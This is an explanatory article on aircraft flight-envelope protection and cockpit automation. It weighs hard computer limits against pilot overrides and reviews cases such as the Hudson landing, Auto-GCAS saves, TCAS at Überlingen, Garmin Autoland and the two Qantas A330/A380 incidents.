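In *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (1999), Ron Rogers, an airline captain writing for the Air Line Pilots Association, pointed to engine thrust as an exception to Boeing's use of soft limits. He wrote that one engine for the 777-200 came with ratings from about 74,500 to 84,600 pounds of thrust, but the software held it to a lower rating on lighter versions of the plane, even in an emergency. McDonnell Douglas instead let MD-90 pilots push the throttles through a gate for extra thrust.

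### The argument for hard limits

To escape terrain or a sudden downdraught, an aircraft immediately needs nearly all the lift its wing can produce. Without a computer-enforced limit, the pilot has to pull close to the stall and stop just short of it, within seconds and under stress. On an Airbus in normal law, the pilot can pull the stick to its stop and the computers keep the aircraft from stalling. The FAA noted in its A350 conditions that pilots used to such limits may feel freer to use full stick, partly because they know the system will protect the structure.

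This works only if engineers put the limits in the right place. A former Airbus test pilot described the process in a Flight Test Safety Workshop talk, *The Safety Value of Protected Flight Controls* (2022). Test crews first find the angle at which the aircraft stalls for every setting of the flaps, slats and speed brakes. They also test the limits across the full range of weight, balance and speed. Engineers then leave a margin below the stall, because an abrupt pull on the stick carries the aircraft slightly past the limit. Too large a margin would restrict ordinary takeoffs and approaches. An expert who could fly right at the edge of the stall might get slightly more performance from the wing than the software allows, but few pilots could do this reliably in an emergency.

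### The argument for an override

Rogers objected that blocking the pilot assumes that the designer has considered every possible situation and has better judgement than the pilot. His main example was an A320 that landed on a wet runway at Warsaw in 1993. Its software allowed reverse thrust only when both main wheels carried enough weight. Because the aircraft skimmed along the water, the wheels stayed too lightly loaded, and the crew could not use reverse thrust until it was too late to stop on the runway. Airbus later changed the logic. This software judged whether the aircraft was on the ground and had nothing to do with stalls or bank angles, but it had the same weakness, because the crew could not override a sensible rule during a landing the engineers had not expected.

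Rogers accepted protections that stop pilots from exceeding the aircraft's structural and aerodynamic limits, but he wanted pilots to have a simple way to reach those limits in an emergency. His position is therefore closer to Airbus's than the usual account of the dispute suggests. They disagree mainly about whether the software's limits match the aircraft's real ones.

Aviation Today (1999) pointed out that the structure has a 50% safety factor above the 2.5 g load factor limit, so it should withstand about 3.8 g. The FAA acknowledged that some pilots had become used to having this extra capacity for avoiding a collision or recovering from a loss of control. Using it risks bending the structure permanently, which certification rules allow above the limit load as long as the structure does not break. The full 3.8 g is also available only above about 1.9 times the stalling speed, because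 at lower speeds the wing stalls first.

China Airlines Flight 006 shows how hard it is to settle from a single case whether the computer should be able to overrule the pilot. In 1985, the crew lost control of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific, and the aircraft rolled and dived about 30,000 feet. The recovery put roughly 5 g on the aircraft and tore off parts of its tail, but the crew landed safely. A computer that limited the aircraft to 2.5 g might have made the recovery too slow, but a hard limit on bank angle might have prevented the dive.

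The F-16 fighter has a hard limit on angle of attack, which engineers set several degrees below the point where the aircraft loses directional stability. In one test flight, described at the Flight Test Safety Workshop, an F-16 exceeded the limit and settled into a deep stall, balanced at a very high angle of attack. The pilot could not bring the nose down with the controls and had to use a special recovery parachute. The flight data showed that he had retained a little pitch control while the software was commanding the nose down. Engineers kept the limit but added a switch that gives the pilot direct control of the horizontal tail when the software cannot recover the aircraft. Pilots have since used it in training to recover from deep stalls.

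A hard limit can also act on a false measurement. In 2008, bad angle-of-attack data led the computers of Qantas Flight 72, an A330, to pitch the nose down in cruise although the aircraft was flying normally. An override would help only if the pilots recognised the error in time, and it would also let a confused crew exceed a correct limit.

Much therefore depends on how often pilots have a good reason to exceed a limit, how often they would do so by mistake, and how much harm would result in each case. If mistakes are far more common and just as deadly, hard limits will save more lives even though they occasionally block the right action.

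### US Airways Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, a US Airways A320 climbing away from LaGuardia Airport in New York hit a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. The captain took over from the first officer and pressed the button that gave his sidestick priority. About three and a half minutes after the collision, he landed the aircraft on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived, five with serious injuries.

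The crew chose the river without help from a computer. Controllers offered runways at LaGuardia and at Teterboro in New Jersey. The captain later told the NTSB that turning back would have been an "irrevocable choice", because he would have had nowhere else to land if the aircraft could not reach the runway. Investigators tested the alternatives in a simulator, using pilots who knew what was coming. In eight of 15 usable runs, the pilot turned immediately and reached a runway. They also tried one run with a 35-second delay, to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand the problem and decide what to do, and that attempt failed.

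The angle-of-attack limit still worked because the hydraulic systems had kept their pressure and the captain had quickly started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that generates electricity. He intended to stay safely above the minimum approach speed, but the aircraft was 15 to 19 knots below it over the last 200 feet. The NTSB attributed this partly to workload and stress.

The A320 has a spoken low-speed warning that might have alerted him. But Airbus had given terrain alerts priority over it, and the terrain system issued 15 of them in the last 300 feet above the water. These alerts probably suppressed the speed warning, which would have been more useful because the crew already knew they were close to the surface.

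The captain began pulling back on the stick at about 100 feet to raise the nose and soften the touchdown. At 50 feet he pulled harder, and he held the stick against its stop for the last two seconds. The NTSB found that the software let him do this without any risk of stalling. But the angle of attack at touchdown was only 13° to 14°, below the 17.5° maximum for that weight and flap setting. An Airbus simulation showed that the computers had weakened his nose-up commands during the last seven seconds.

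According to a technical passage quoted in *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, the part of the software responsible was a feedback term that damps the phugoid, a slow oscillation in which an aircraft alternately descends, gaining speed, and climbs, losing it. This damping normally steadies the aircraft, but here it also reduced the aircraft's response when the pilot urgently needed to raise the nose.

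Investigators did not establish how much softer the landing would have been without this effect. The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, a page of lessons from the accident, states that the protection "inhibited the flare". The NTSB wrote that the aircraft had delivered its maximum performance for the conditions, presumably meaning the most that the control law would permit, since about 3.5° of angle of attack remained unused. The agency also found that the low airspeed contributed to the fast descent at touchdown, 12.5 feet per second, and to the damage that let water into the rear fuselage.

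Pilots in the simulator also found the landing very hard. They aimed to meet the water at an angle of 0.5°, but in 11 of 12 usable attempts they came down at between 1.5° and 3.6°, compared with 3.4° on the real flight. These attempts were also in an A320 simulator, so they cannot show what a pilot could have done without the limits. Soft limits would have given the captain access to the remaining 3.5°, but they would also have allowed him to stall just above the river, when he was flying slower than he realised.

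The captain had chosen where to land, but in the last few seconds the software controlled how far the nose could rise. Airbus had not taught pilots that the software could weaken their commands in this way. The NTSB concluded that training on this would help pilots understand how the nose responds near the limit, and recommended that the FAA require it.

### Do accident rates favour either design?

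Airbus reports that loss-of-control accidents are 89% less common in the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. But it includes the Boeing 777 and 787 among these aircraft, so the figure does not separate hard limits from soft ones. As with the overall accident rate, other advances in aviation may explain part of the improvement.

Comparing all Airbuses with all Boeings would not solve the problem. The A300 and A310 lack Airbus's full set of fly-by-wire protections, and the 737 has no soft-limit system like the 777's. The two 737 MAX crashes would count against Boeing, but they provide little evidence about the 777's soft limits. Airlines that fly different types may also differ in their routes, training and maintenance. Accidents in alternate law would complicate the comparison further. Air France 447 was an Airbus with hard limits, but the limit that could have prevented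 the stall was no longer active.

Even a perfectly matched comparison would need an enormous number of flights. Suppose one design had a fatal loss-of-control accident every 20 million flights, and the other had one every 40 million. After 200 million flights with each, we would expect ten accidents with the first and five with the second. But if the designs were equally safe, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time. All the world's airlines together take more than five years to make 200 million flights.

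The Economist's *Humans struggle to cope when automation fails* reported in 2019 that pilots argue about the two systems but that neither is considered safer. The industry's advice to manufacturers also favours neither. SKYbrary's *SE040*, a safety measure aimed at fatal losses of control, calls for new designs to protect against stalls and steep banks "using hard or soft limits". Regulators have accepted both. The FAA found no safety reason to prohibit the A350's hard load limit, and in 2023 it issued conditions for another design to keep its protections from interfering with the manoeuvres a pilot needs in an emergency.

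## When does the automation rescue the pilots?

Envelope protection protects against only some of the mistakes pilots can make. A crew can fly into a mountain, or pass out with the autopilot on, without coming near a limit on speed, bank or angle of attack. Airliners carry other systems for those dangers, but most only issue warnings, which a pilot still has to notice, believe and respond to correctly.

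| Failure | What catches it on most airliners | Does a pilot still have to act? |
|---|---|---|
| Flying into terrain | Terrain warning | Yes |
| Colliding with another aircraft | Collision avoidance system | Yes, unless the autopilot can fly the escape |
| Stalling | Stall warning, plus envelope protection on some types | Yes, unless the protection prevents the stall |
| Flying too fast | Overspeed warning; on some fly-by-wire types the computers also raise the nose | Usually |
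| Lack of oxygen | Cabin altitude warning; a few types can descend automatically | Usually |
| Incapacitation of one pilot | The other pilot | Yes |

The best measure of such a system would be its catch rate, the share of the pilots' dangerous failures that it detects and corrects in time. Catch rates are hard to calculate. Investigators study airliner crashes closely, but a rescued flight usually lands normally, and someone then has to judge whether it would have crashed without the system.

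### Flying into the ground

The terrain warnings that US airlines adopted in the mid-1970s relied on the radio altimeter. The computer tracked how fast the aircraft's height above the ground was shrinking. An aircraft 1,500 feet above the ground, with that height shrinking by 3,000 feet a minute, would hit the ground in 30 seconds. Because the altimeter pointed straight down, the system gave little warning of a steep mountainside ahead. In 1995, the crew of American Airlines Flight 965 had about 12 seconds of warning before their Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people.

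Newer systems project the aircraft's path over a stored terrain map. A typical system issues a caution about 60 seconds before the predicted impact and a warning to pull up about 30 seconds before. At 250 knots, those times correspond to roughly four and two nautical miles. US regulators required such systems on all turbine-powered airliners by 2005.

By one commonly quoted count, large passenger aircraft had about 3.5 fatal crashes of this kind a year before terrain warnings, and about two a year once airlines began to install them. Traffic was growing, so the rate per flight fell even more. Air traffic control radar and landing aids also improved in those years and probably account for part of the drop.

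A warning can still fail if the crew doesn't believe it. In 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia approached Mount Salak in cloud. The terrain warning sounded 38 seconds before impact. The captain assumed the terrain database was wrong and switched the warning off. All 45 people on board died. Investigators found in a simulator that the crew could have avoided the crash if they had started climbing as late as 24 seconds after the first warning.

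Warnings did much less for fighter pilots. Engineers added six different ground warning systems to the F-16 over the years, but the rate of such crashes per flight hour did not change, Air Force programme manager Amy Burns told Air Force Magazine. Many of the pilots who crashed could not have responded to any warning because they were disoriented or had lost consciousness in a hard turn, which drains blood from the brain. A pilot who passes out this way is unconscious for about 12 seconds on average and needs another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). Early warnings also annoyed pilots, who sometimes ignored them or switched them off.

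### Taking control at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, can take control from the pilot to keep an aircraft from hitting the ground. The US Air Force began installing it on F-16s in 2014, after three decades of development with NASA and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes how it works. The computer locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map and builds a profile of the ground nearby. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g. When that path is about to touch the terrain, allowing for errors in the map and sensors, the computer flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

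*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the designers' goals in order of priority: doing no harm, not getting in the pilot's way, and avoiding the ground. Fighter pilots often dive at the ground on purpose, and if the system interfered too often, they would switch it off and lose its protection.

To find out how late an automatic recovery should begin for pilots to accept it, engineers had test pilots fly toward terrain and pull up when they reached their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety so the engineers could tell whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The engineers concluded that pilots would accept an automatic recovery that began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull-up would still clear the ground. According to Air Force Magazine, the finished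 system acts with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left.

Earlier systems used height to decide when to warn, which works badly for an aircraft that can dive at any angle. Suppose a fighter diving at 250 metres per second (about 560 mph) pulls up with a net acceleration of 4 g. Its path is an arc with a radius of about 1,600 metres, which is the speed squared divided by the acceleration. Pulling out takes about 700 feet of height from a 30° dive and about 2,600 feet from a 60° dive. An alert set at 2,600 feet would go off needlessly in the shallow dive, but lowering it to 700 feet would make it far too late for the steep one.

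The pilot can also add to the recovery. In one rescue, the pilot pulled 7 g and levelled off about 1,300 feet higher than the computer would have alone.

In 2022 the Air Force credited Auto-GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, and The Aviationist still used that count in November 2025. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* also lists 12 F-16s, with 13 pilots aboard, but the company accepts only one of the three F-22 saves, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet*. In that case, a disoriented pilot over Alaska had rolled almost upside down and was diving at about 600 mph. In one of the disputed cases, from 2016, the system only sounded an alert, and the pilot recovered the aircraft himself. The Air Force Safety Center counted it as a save because he had not realised he was descending and, without the alert, would probably have hit the water or gone below his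 minimum altitude.

The F-16 saves are some of the best evidence that automation rescues pilots. Flight data show where each aircraft was heading and how little time was left, which leaves less doubt about what would have happened without the system. The number of saves alone doesn't show what share of crashes the system prevents, because that also depends on how many equipped aircraft crashed anyway. Lyons and colleagues say the system is designed to prevent up to 98% of the crashes of this kind in the historical record. They also warn that pilots who expect it to save them may fly more aggressively, which would reduce the benefit.

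Neither study of the F-16 system gives a rate of unnecessary activations in service, but the test pilots whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed said they trusted it mainly because it did not give false alarms. A version for light aircraft did much worse on false alarms. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) ran more than 60,000 simulated cases for the FAA, and the system prevented the crash in 98.5% of them. When they checked it against recordings of more than 8,000 real flights, they found that it would have taken control unnecessarily on over 30% of them, mostly near airports, where pilots fly toward the ground to land.

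Airliners cannot pull 5 g, so a computer would have to act much earlier, when the crew might still have a good reason for being where they are. A straight pull-up may also be the wrong escape for a heavy aircraft. Burns told Air Force Magazine that a loaded C-130 transport might do better to turn away from a mountain than try to climb over it.

The US Navy and Marine Corps are adopting automatic recovery for their F/A-18s. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) reports that one test squadron made 16 flights over desert and mountains just to check that the Marine version did not activate when there was no danger of hitting the ground.

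### Colliding with another aircraft

The airliner collision avoidance system, TCAS, sends out radio signals that make nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. It works out their distance from the time each reply takes. To estimate the time to a collision, it could simply divide the distance by the closing speed. But two aircraft that drift together slowly can get dangerously close while that figure still looks comfortable. TCAS therefore uses an adjusted formula:

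time = (r² − d²) / (r × closing speed)

Here r is the current distance and d is a minimum distance, 1.1 nautical miles at high altitude. When the aircraft are far apart, the result is almost the same as simple division would give. As r shrinks to d, the result falls to zero, no matter how slowly the aircraft are closing.

Above 20,000 feet, TCAS alerts the crew to traffic when the two aircraft are 48 seconds from their closest approach. At 35 seconds, it issues an instruction to climb or descend if they are also likely to pass too close vertically. Two jets flying head-on at 480 knots each would be just over nine nautical miles apart when the instruction came. The computer projects the results of a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot takes about five seconds to respond, and normally picks the one that gives more vertical separation. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers exchange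 signals so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

This works only if neither crew does the opposite of what its collision-avoidance system instructs. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and part of his conflict alert. He noticed the conflict late and instructed the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision.

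Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out the instruction to climb, but the crew kept descending. The controller, who could not see the TCAS instructions, repeated his instruction to descend. The 757's crew followed TCAS and descended too. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, most of them schoolchildren.

The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule to follow. German investigators found that the international guidance on TCAS was incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's own manual gave priority to air traffic control. In January 2001, a Japan Airlines 747 had also followed a controller's instruction to descend while TCAS called for a climb, and it narrowly missed another of the airline's jets.

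In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation standards, made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The main reason is that the computers on the two aircraft coordinate which one will climb, and a controller's instruction could conflict with that, even if the controller has a better view of the surrounding traffic. Engineers later improved the software so that it can reverse an instruction if the other crew is not complying. Since 2009, some Airbus autopilots have also been able to fly the avoidance manoeuvre.

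TCAS could also give crews more time. *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed* (Morast, 2026) recommends combining it with ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast.

TCAS doesn't protect aircraft from collisions on a runway. In 2023, a FedEx crew landing in fog at Austin, Texas, saw a Southwest jet on the runway just in time to pull up. According to AviationPros' *This New Tech Could Help Prevent Future Runway Crashes*, new Honeywell software that warns pilots directly of traffic on the runway could have given them another 28 seconds. The software might not have helped at LaGuardia in March 2026, when a fire truck crossed in front of a landing aircraft and both pilots died. The controller had cleared the truck to cross only 12 seconds before touchdown.

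### Stalls and overspeeds

Most airliners without envelope protection warn of a stall by shaking the control column. Some also have a device that pushes the column forward to lower the nose. In 2009, the captain of Colgan Air Flight 3407, a turboprop approaching Buffalo, New York, received the warning in time to prevent a stall but pulled back on the column. When the device pushed the column forward, he overpowered it and kept pulling. The aircraft stalled and crashed, and 50 people died.

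The usual protection against excessive speed is a loud warning. On a fly-by-wire Airbus in normal law, the computers also raise the nose, which slows the aircraft even if the pilot does nothing.

If these protections work, airliners that have them should lose control less often. Airbus sorts jets into four generations: the first jets of the 1950s, their successors of the 1960s and 1970s, jets with electronic displays and flight management systems from around 1980, and fly-by-wire jets with envelope protection from 1988. Airbus puts the reduction in loss-of-control accidents at 89%, so protected aircraft have about one for every nine in unprotected aircraft over the same number of flights.

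Some of that gap could reflect which airlines fly the aircraft. Suppose that well-run airlines lose control once in 20 million flights and badly run ones once in 2 million, whichever aircraft they fly. If the well-run airlines make 90% of the flights in new aircraft but only 30% of those in old ones, the new aircraft will have 74% fewer of these accidents per flight, even if envelope protection does nothing. Newer aircraft also have better displays and more reliable equipment, and pilots' training in recovering from unusual attitudes has improved.

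Explaining the whole 89% this way would require an even more lopsided split between airlines. There is also a physical reason to expect a benefit, because a pilot who pulled back as the Colgan captain did could not stall an Airbus in normal law. So envelope protection probably prevents many of these accidents, but the comparison cannot show how many.

### Lack of oxygen and incapacitation

If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the pilots have less than a minute to put on oxygen masks before they can no longer think clearly. A horn sounds when the air in the cabin gets too thin, but on many airliners nothing else happens unless a pilot acts.

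In 2005, the crew of Helios Airways Flight 522, a Boeing 737 leaving Cyprus, took off with the pressurisation set to manual. When the cabin pressure warning horn sounded, they mistook it for a different warning that used the same sound. They lost consciousness during the climb. The autopilot was working normally, but nobody had designed it to recognise that the crew needed help, so it followed the programmed route to Athens and circled there until the fuel ran out. All 121 people on board died.

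Some newer aircraft, including the Airbus A350, can descend automatically after a loss of cabin pressure. Garmin's Autoland, a system for small aircraft, can also land the plane. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft or the cabin loses pressure. It then chooses an airport, plans a route around terrain and bad weather, and radios air traffic control. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* adds that it lowers the flaps and landing gear, brakes to a stop on the runway and shuts down the engines.

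Autoland's first real emergency was on 20 December 2025. A twin-turboprop Beechcraft King Air B200 took off from Aspen, Colorado, at about 1:43 p.m. with two pilots and no passengers. The plane was built in 1984 and had been retrofitted with Autoland ten months earlier. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, it suddenly lost cabin pressure, and the pilots put on their oxygen masks. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the emergency descent and Autoland systems then engaged automatically because the air in the cabin had become too thin.

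Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and began broadcasting on the emergency frequency and the airport's frequency. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* quotes one message announcing "pilot incapacitation" and a landing on runway 30 right in 19 minutes. But both pilots were conscious. A pilot in another aircraft told AIN that he heard someone, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure a couple of times, and then heard nothing more.

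The controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a working radio, cleared it to land on any runway and held other traffic. The plane flew a wide circle, lined up with the runway and landed at about 2:20 p.m., and nobody was hurt.

The pilots could have switched Autoland off at any time. Buffalo River's chief executive, Chris Townsley, said they left it on because they were flying over mountains in cloud and icing conditions and did not know why the pressure had failed. He also cited the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function". The crew watched how it performed and stood ready to take over.

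Autoland reduced the crew's work while they dealt with an unexplained failure, but nobody knows how they would have managed without it. A reader commenting on Ryan's report for AVweb, *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, thought the pilots should have taken over. By the reader's reconstruction, the aircraft stayed at 18,000 feet for about ten minutes while it crossed the mountains, although lower ground to the west would have allowed an earlier descent. The reader suggested that fear and training had left the pilots conscious but unable to act. That is speculation, and Townsley defended the pilots' judgement, but the route matters because ten minutes at that height could have been dangerous if the masks had failed.

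The false message was itself a problem, because the controller had to plan for two unconscious pilots when the pilots were conscious and might take over at any moment. If the system had broadcast only that cabin pressure had failed and Autoland was flying, the message would have been accurate whether or not the pilots were conscious.

By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, but this landing was still its only recorded use in an emergency, according to Daleo (2026) in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*. Nearly 250 of those aircraft were retrofits, according to Walsh (2026) in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*. The landing proved that the whole sequence can work outside a test, but it is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that failed half the time would still have an even chance of succeeding on its first attempt. Autoland has not yet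 rescued anyone from the emergency it was mainly built for, in which the only pilot collapses.

### A pilot who means to crash

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit of his Airbus A320 during cruise from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The first officer, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The autopilot began the descent, which lasted about ten minutes. For roughly the last six minutes, the captain tried to get back through the cockpit door, which the industry had reinforced after the September 11 attacks to keep hijackers out. The aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, and all 150 people on board died.

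Envelope protection did not intervene, because the aircraft stayed within the system's limits on speed, pitch and bank. The terrain warning sounded before impact, but the only person who could respond to it wanted to crash. The autopilot had no rule against a target altitude below the mountains ahead.

Engineers could add such a rule, or fit airliners with something like Auto-GCAS. But to stop a pilot like Lubitz, they would also have to prevent pilots from switching the protection off. The crew would then have no defence if the system acted on a false measurement, as the computers of Qantas Flight 72 did. Engineers would have to weigh a very rare deliberate act against faults that may also be very rare, with little data on either.

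European regulators focused on the crew instead. Within days of the crash, they recommended that airlines keep two people in the cockpit at all times, but in 2016 they let airlines drop the practice if other safeguards were adequate. They later required airlines to assess pilots psychologically before hiring them and to give them access to a support programme.

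## When do pilots rescue the automation?

When Auto-GCAS saves an F-16, the flight recording shows how close the aircraft came to the ground. Pilots who rescue the automation usually leave weaker evidence. They may switch off a faulty system or ignore a false warning, which leaves only an entry in the maintenance log. The best-documented cases are those that went badly enough for accident investigators to study.

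### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board, cruising at 37,000 feet. Three separate units measured its speed, altitude, attitude and angle of attack. At about 12:40 p.m., one of them began sending short bursts of wrong values, or spikes. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report, the unit was probably attaching the label for one measurement to the value of another.

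The autopilot disconnected two seconds later and the captain began flying by hand. The crew then received contradictory stall and overspeed warnings. The speed and altitude on the captain's display fluctuated, but the first officer's display and the standby instruments stayed steady. Nothing else suggested that the aircraft was close to a stall or flying too fast. The captain therefore flew by the steady instruments and had a colleague call the first officer back from a rest break.

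Two minutes after the first spikes, the flight control computers abruptly pushed the nose down. The captain pulled back on his stick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The nose reached 8.4° below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 690 feet in 23 seconds. The movement threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. Less than three minutes later, the computers pushed the nose down again, but less violently.

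The software had a defence against bad data. It compared the three angle-of-attack readings and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two strayed from the others, it used a stored value for the next 1.2 seconds. But a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through. The crew had also been comparing three sources, but they could draw on two minutes of strange readings, while the software handled each spike as a new event.

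The pilots never found the cause. Messages appeared on the alert display faster than the crew could clear them, and they concluded that the display was no longer useful. Qantas engineers on the ground noticed that many of the messages involved the same unit, but they had no remedy. They later suggested switching off one of the flight control computers, which made no difference. The captain flew without autopilot or autothrottle, adjusted the horizontal tail by hand and descended cautiously to Learmonth, the nearest suitable airport. He landed 50 minutes after the first pitch-down. Eight days later, according to the ATSB, Airbus told crews to switch off the faulty unit if this happened again, and it then redesigned the software.

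It is hard to say how much harm the crew prevented. The ATSB considered it very unlikely that the software flaw could have led to anything worse. The first pitch-down command lasted less than two seconds, and the captain could do nothing to shorten it. The pilots then had to fly the aircraft for most of an hour while rejecting a stream of false warnings. They also had to take over braking and cabin pressure control because the automatic systems had failed. They did more to make up for the lost automation than to stop the dive. At 37,000 feet, they also had more height in which to recover than two 737 MAX crews who later faced false angle-of-attack data just after takeoff.

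### Qantas Flight 32

On 4 November 2010, four minutes after an Airbus A380 left Singapore for Sydney, a turbine disc burst in one of its four engines. The ATSB's report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), describes how fragments tore through the left wing and cut about 650 wires. Fuel leaked from the wing, and the aircraft lost one of its hydraulic systems, its automatic thrust, part of its braking and the ability to dump fuel. The alert display filled with messages, many with their own procedure.

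The captain set the autopilot to hold altitude and heading. He expected the engines to reduce thrust as the aircraft levelled off, and when they didn't, he pulled the levers back himself. The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so the crew circled near the airport while they worked through the messages. They told controllers that this would take about 30 minutes, but it took 50.

The crew did not follow every procedure to the end. When more messages about the fuel system appeared, they stopped moving fuel between tanks because they did not know whether the damaged system was sound. The second officer went into the cabin to look at the wing. A passenger who was also a Qantas pilot pointed out a leak on a seat screen showing the view from the tail camera.

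The crew then used a computer program to check whether the aircraft could stop on the runway. The program multiplied the normal landing distance by a factor for each failed system. It added a safety margin to each factor if the aircraft was at or below the maximum landing weight, but added the margin only once if the aircraft was heavier. The crew first entered the maximum landing weight and nine failed systems, and the program returned "no result" because the calculated distance was longer than the runway. Applying a 10% margin nine times, for example, would more than double the distance.

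The aircraft was 41 tonnes over the maximum landing weight. When the crew entered the true figure, the program calculated that they could stop with 100 metres to spare. They were right to enter the real weight, but the program produced a usable answer because it wrongly calculated that the heavier aircraft needed less runway. They stopped about 150 metres from the end of the 4,000-metre runway. Airbus later calculated that full braking throughout would have stopped the aircraft in 2,300 metres.

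The pilots still had to decide how to get 440 passengers off. Fuel was leaking near very hot brakes, and one engine on the damaged side would not shut down. Firefighters were covering the fuel with foam, so the crew used stairs on the other side instead of the escape slides, and nobody was hurt. In an American study cited by the ATSB, 8% of people in emergency evacuations were injured, which would have meant about 35 of these passengers.

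The automation also helped the crew. The autopilot kept working and flew the aircraft for most of the time they spent on the messages. During the approach, two genuine warnings of low speed and thrust prompted the captain to add power.

The crew was also unusually large. Besides the captain, first officer and second officer, the cockpit held a captain training to assess other pilots and another captain supervising him. The ATSB found that the captain and first officer dealt with the alerts as they had been trained to and gave the others supporting jobs, such as the landing calculation. Two pilots would have had to do all of this themselves or leave some of it undone.

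### The JetBlue pitch-down

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 cruising from Cancún to Newark pitched down without any command from the pilots. EASA wrote in its emergency directive on the problem that the autopilot stayed on throughout and that the aircraft lost altitude only briefly. The crew diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital.

Airbus identified a possible cause in one of the computers that control the elevators and ailerons. It warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in computers running a recent version of the software. On 28 November, Airbus told airlines to fix the computers, and EASA required the fix before an affected aircraft's next normal flight. About 6,000 A320-family aircraft were affected. Most only needed the previous version of the software, which took a few hours to install, but some older aircraft needed new hardware. The ATSB had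 considered a high-energy particle as a possible trigger for the Qantas 72 fault too, but lacked the evidence to decide.

The JetBlue pilots had less to rescue than either Qantas crew. They could not see that data inside a computer had changed, and the autopilot was still flying the aircraft after the nose dropped. They helped mainly by getting injured people to a hospital quickly. Only engineers and regulators could protect the other 6,000 aircraft.

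### False positions from satellites

Interference with satellite navigation is much more common, especially on routes near wars. Reports of jamming and spoofing rose sharply from 2023 to 2025, according to IATA.

Jamming drowns out the satellite signal, so the receiver usually shows that it has lost its position. The flight management system then relies on inertial navigation and radio beacons. Inertial navigation typically drifts by a mile or so every hour, which is tolerable in cruise but too much for an approach that depends on satellite positions, so the crew has to find another way to land. On Qantas 72, fault messages rather than jamming kept the crew from loading a satellite approach, and they landed by eye in clear weather.

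Spoofing is harder to catch because the receiver may show a false position as valid. The map may suddenly shift, the cockpit clock may show the wrong time, or the satellite position may move away from the inertial one. A crew that notices these signs can stop the flight management system from using satellite data, steer by radio beacons and ask a controller to confirm the aircraft's position.

A false position can also set off the terrain warning over flat ground or open sea. Crews who often fly through spoofing may learn to disregard these warnings. Regular false alarms make it easier to disbelieve a correct warning, as the captain who crashed into Mount Salak in 2012 did.

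IATA's figures cover only reported interference. A crew that did not notice a small position error would not report it, so the figures cannot show what share of spoofing pilots catch.

### How often do pilots step in?

In 2013, PARC/CAST, a joint government and industry working group, found that pilots managed an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. According to a white paper from the pilots' union site Cleared to Dream, the figure comes from line audits, in which trained observers watch crews in the cockpit. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) add in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* that crews recover seamlessly from most of these malfunctions.

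Jon Holbrook, a cognitive scientist at NASA, used the 20% figure to compare how often pilots help with how often people's errors contribute to accidents. Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, sets out the calculation in steps:

1. From 2007 to 2016, the world's commercial jets made 244 million departures and had 388 accidents.
2. If human error played a part in 80% of the accidents, it contributed to about 310.
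3. The other 243,999,612 flights had no accident. If pilots managed a malfunction on 20% of them, they did so on about 48.8 million flights.
4. Dividing 48.8 million by 310 gives about 157,000 interventions for each accident linked to human error.

Holbrook called this a thought experiment. He was answering Uber, which was planning a service of small flying taxis and had argued in 2016 that full autonomy would be safest because pilot error was a leading cause of fatal crashes. But accident records leave out the flights on which pilots kept a problem from becoming an accident, so those records alone cannot show whether full autonomy would be safest.

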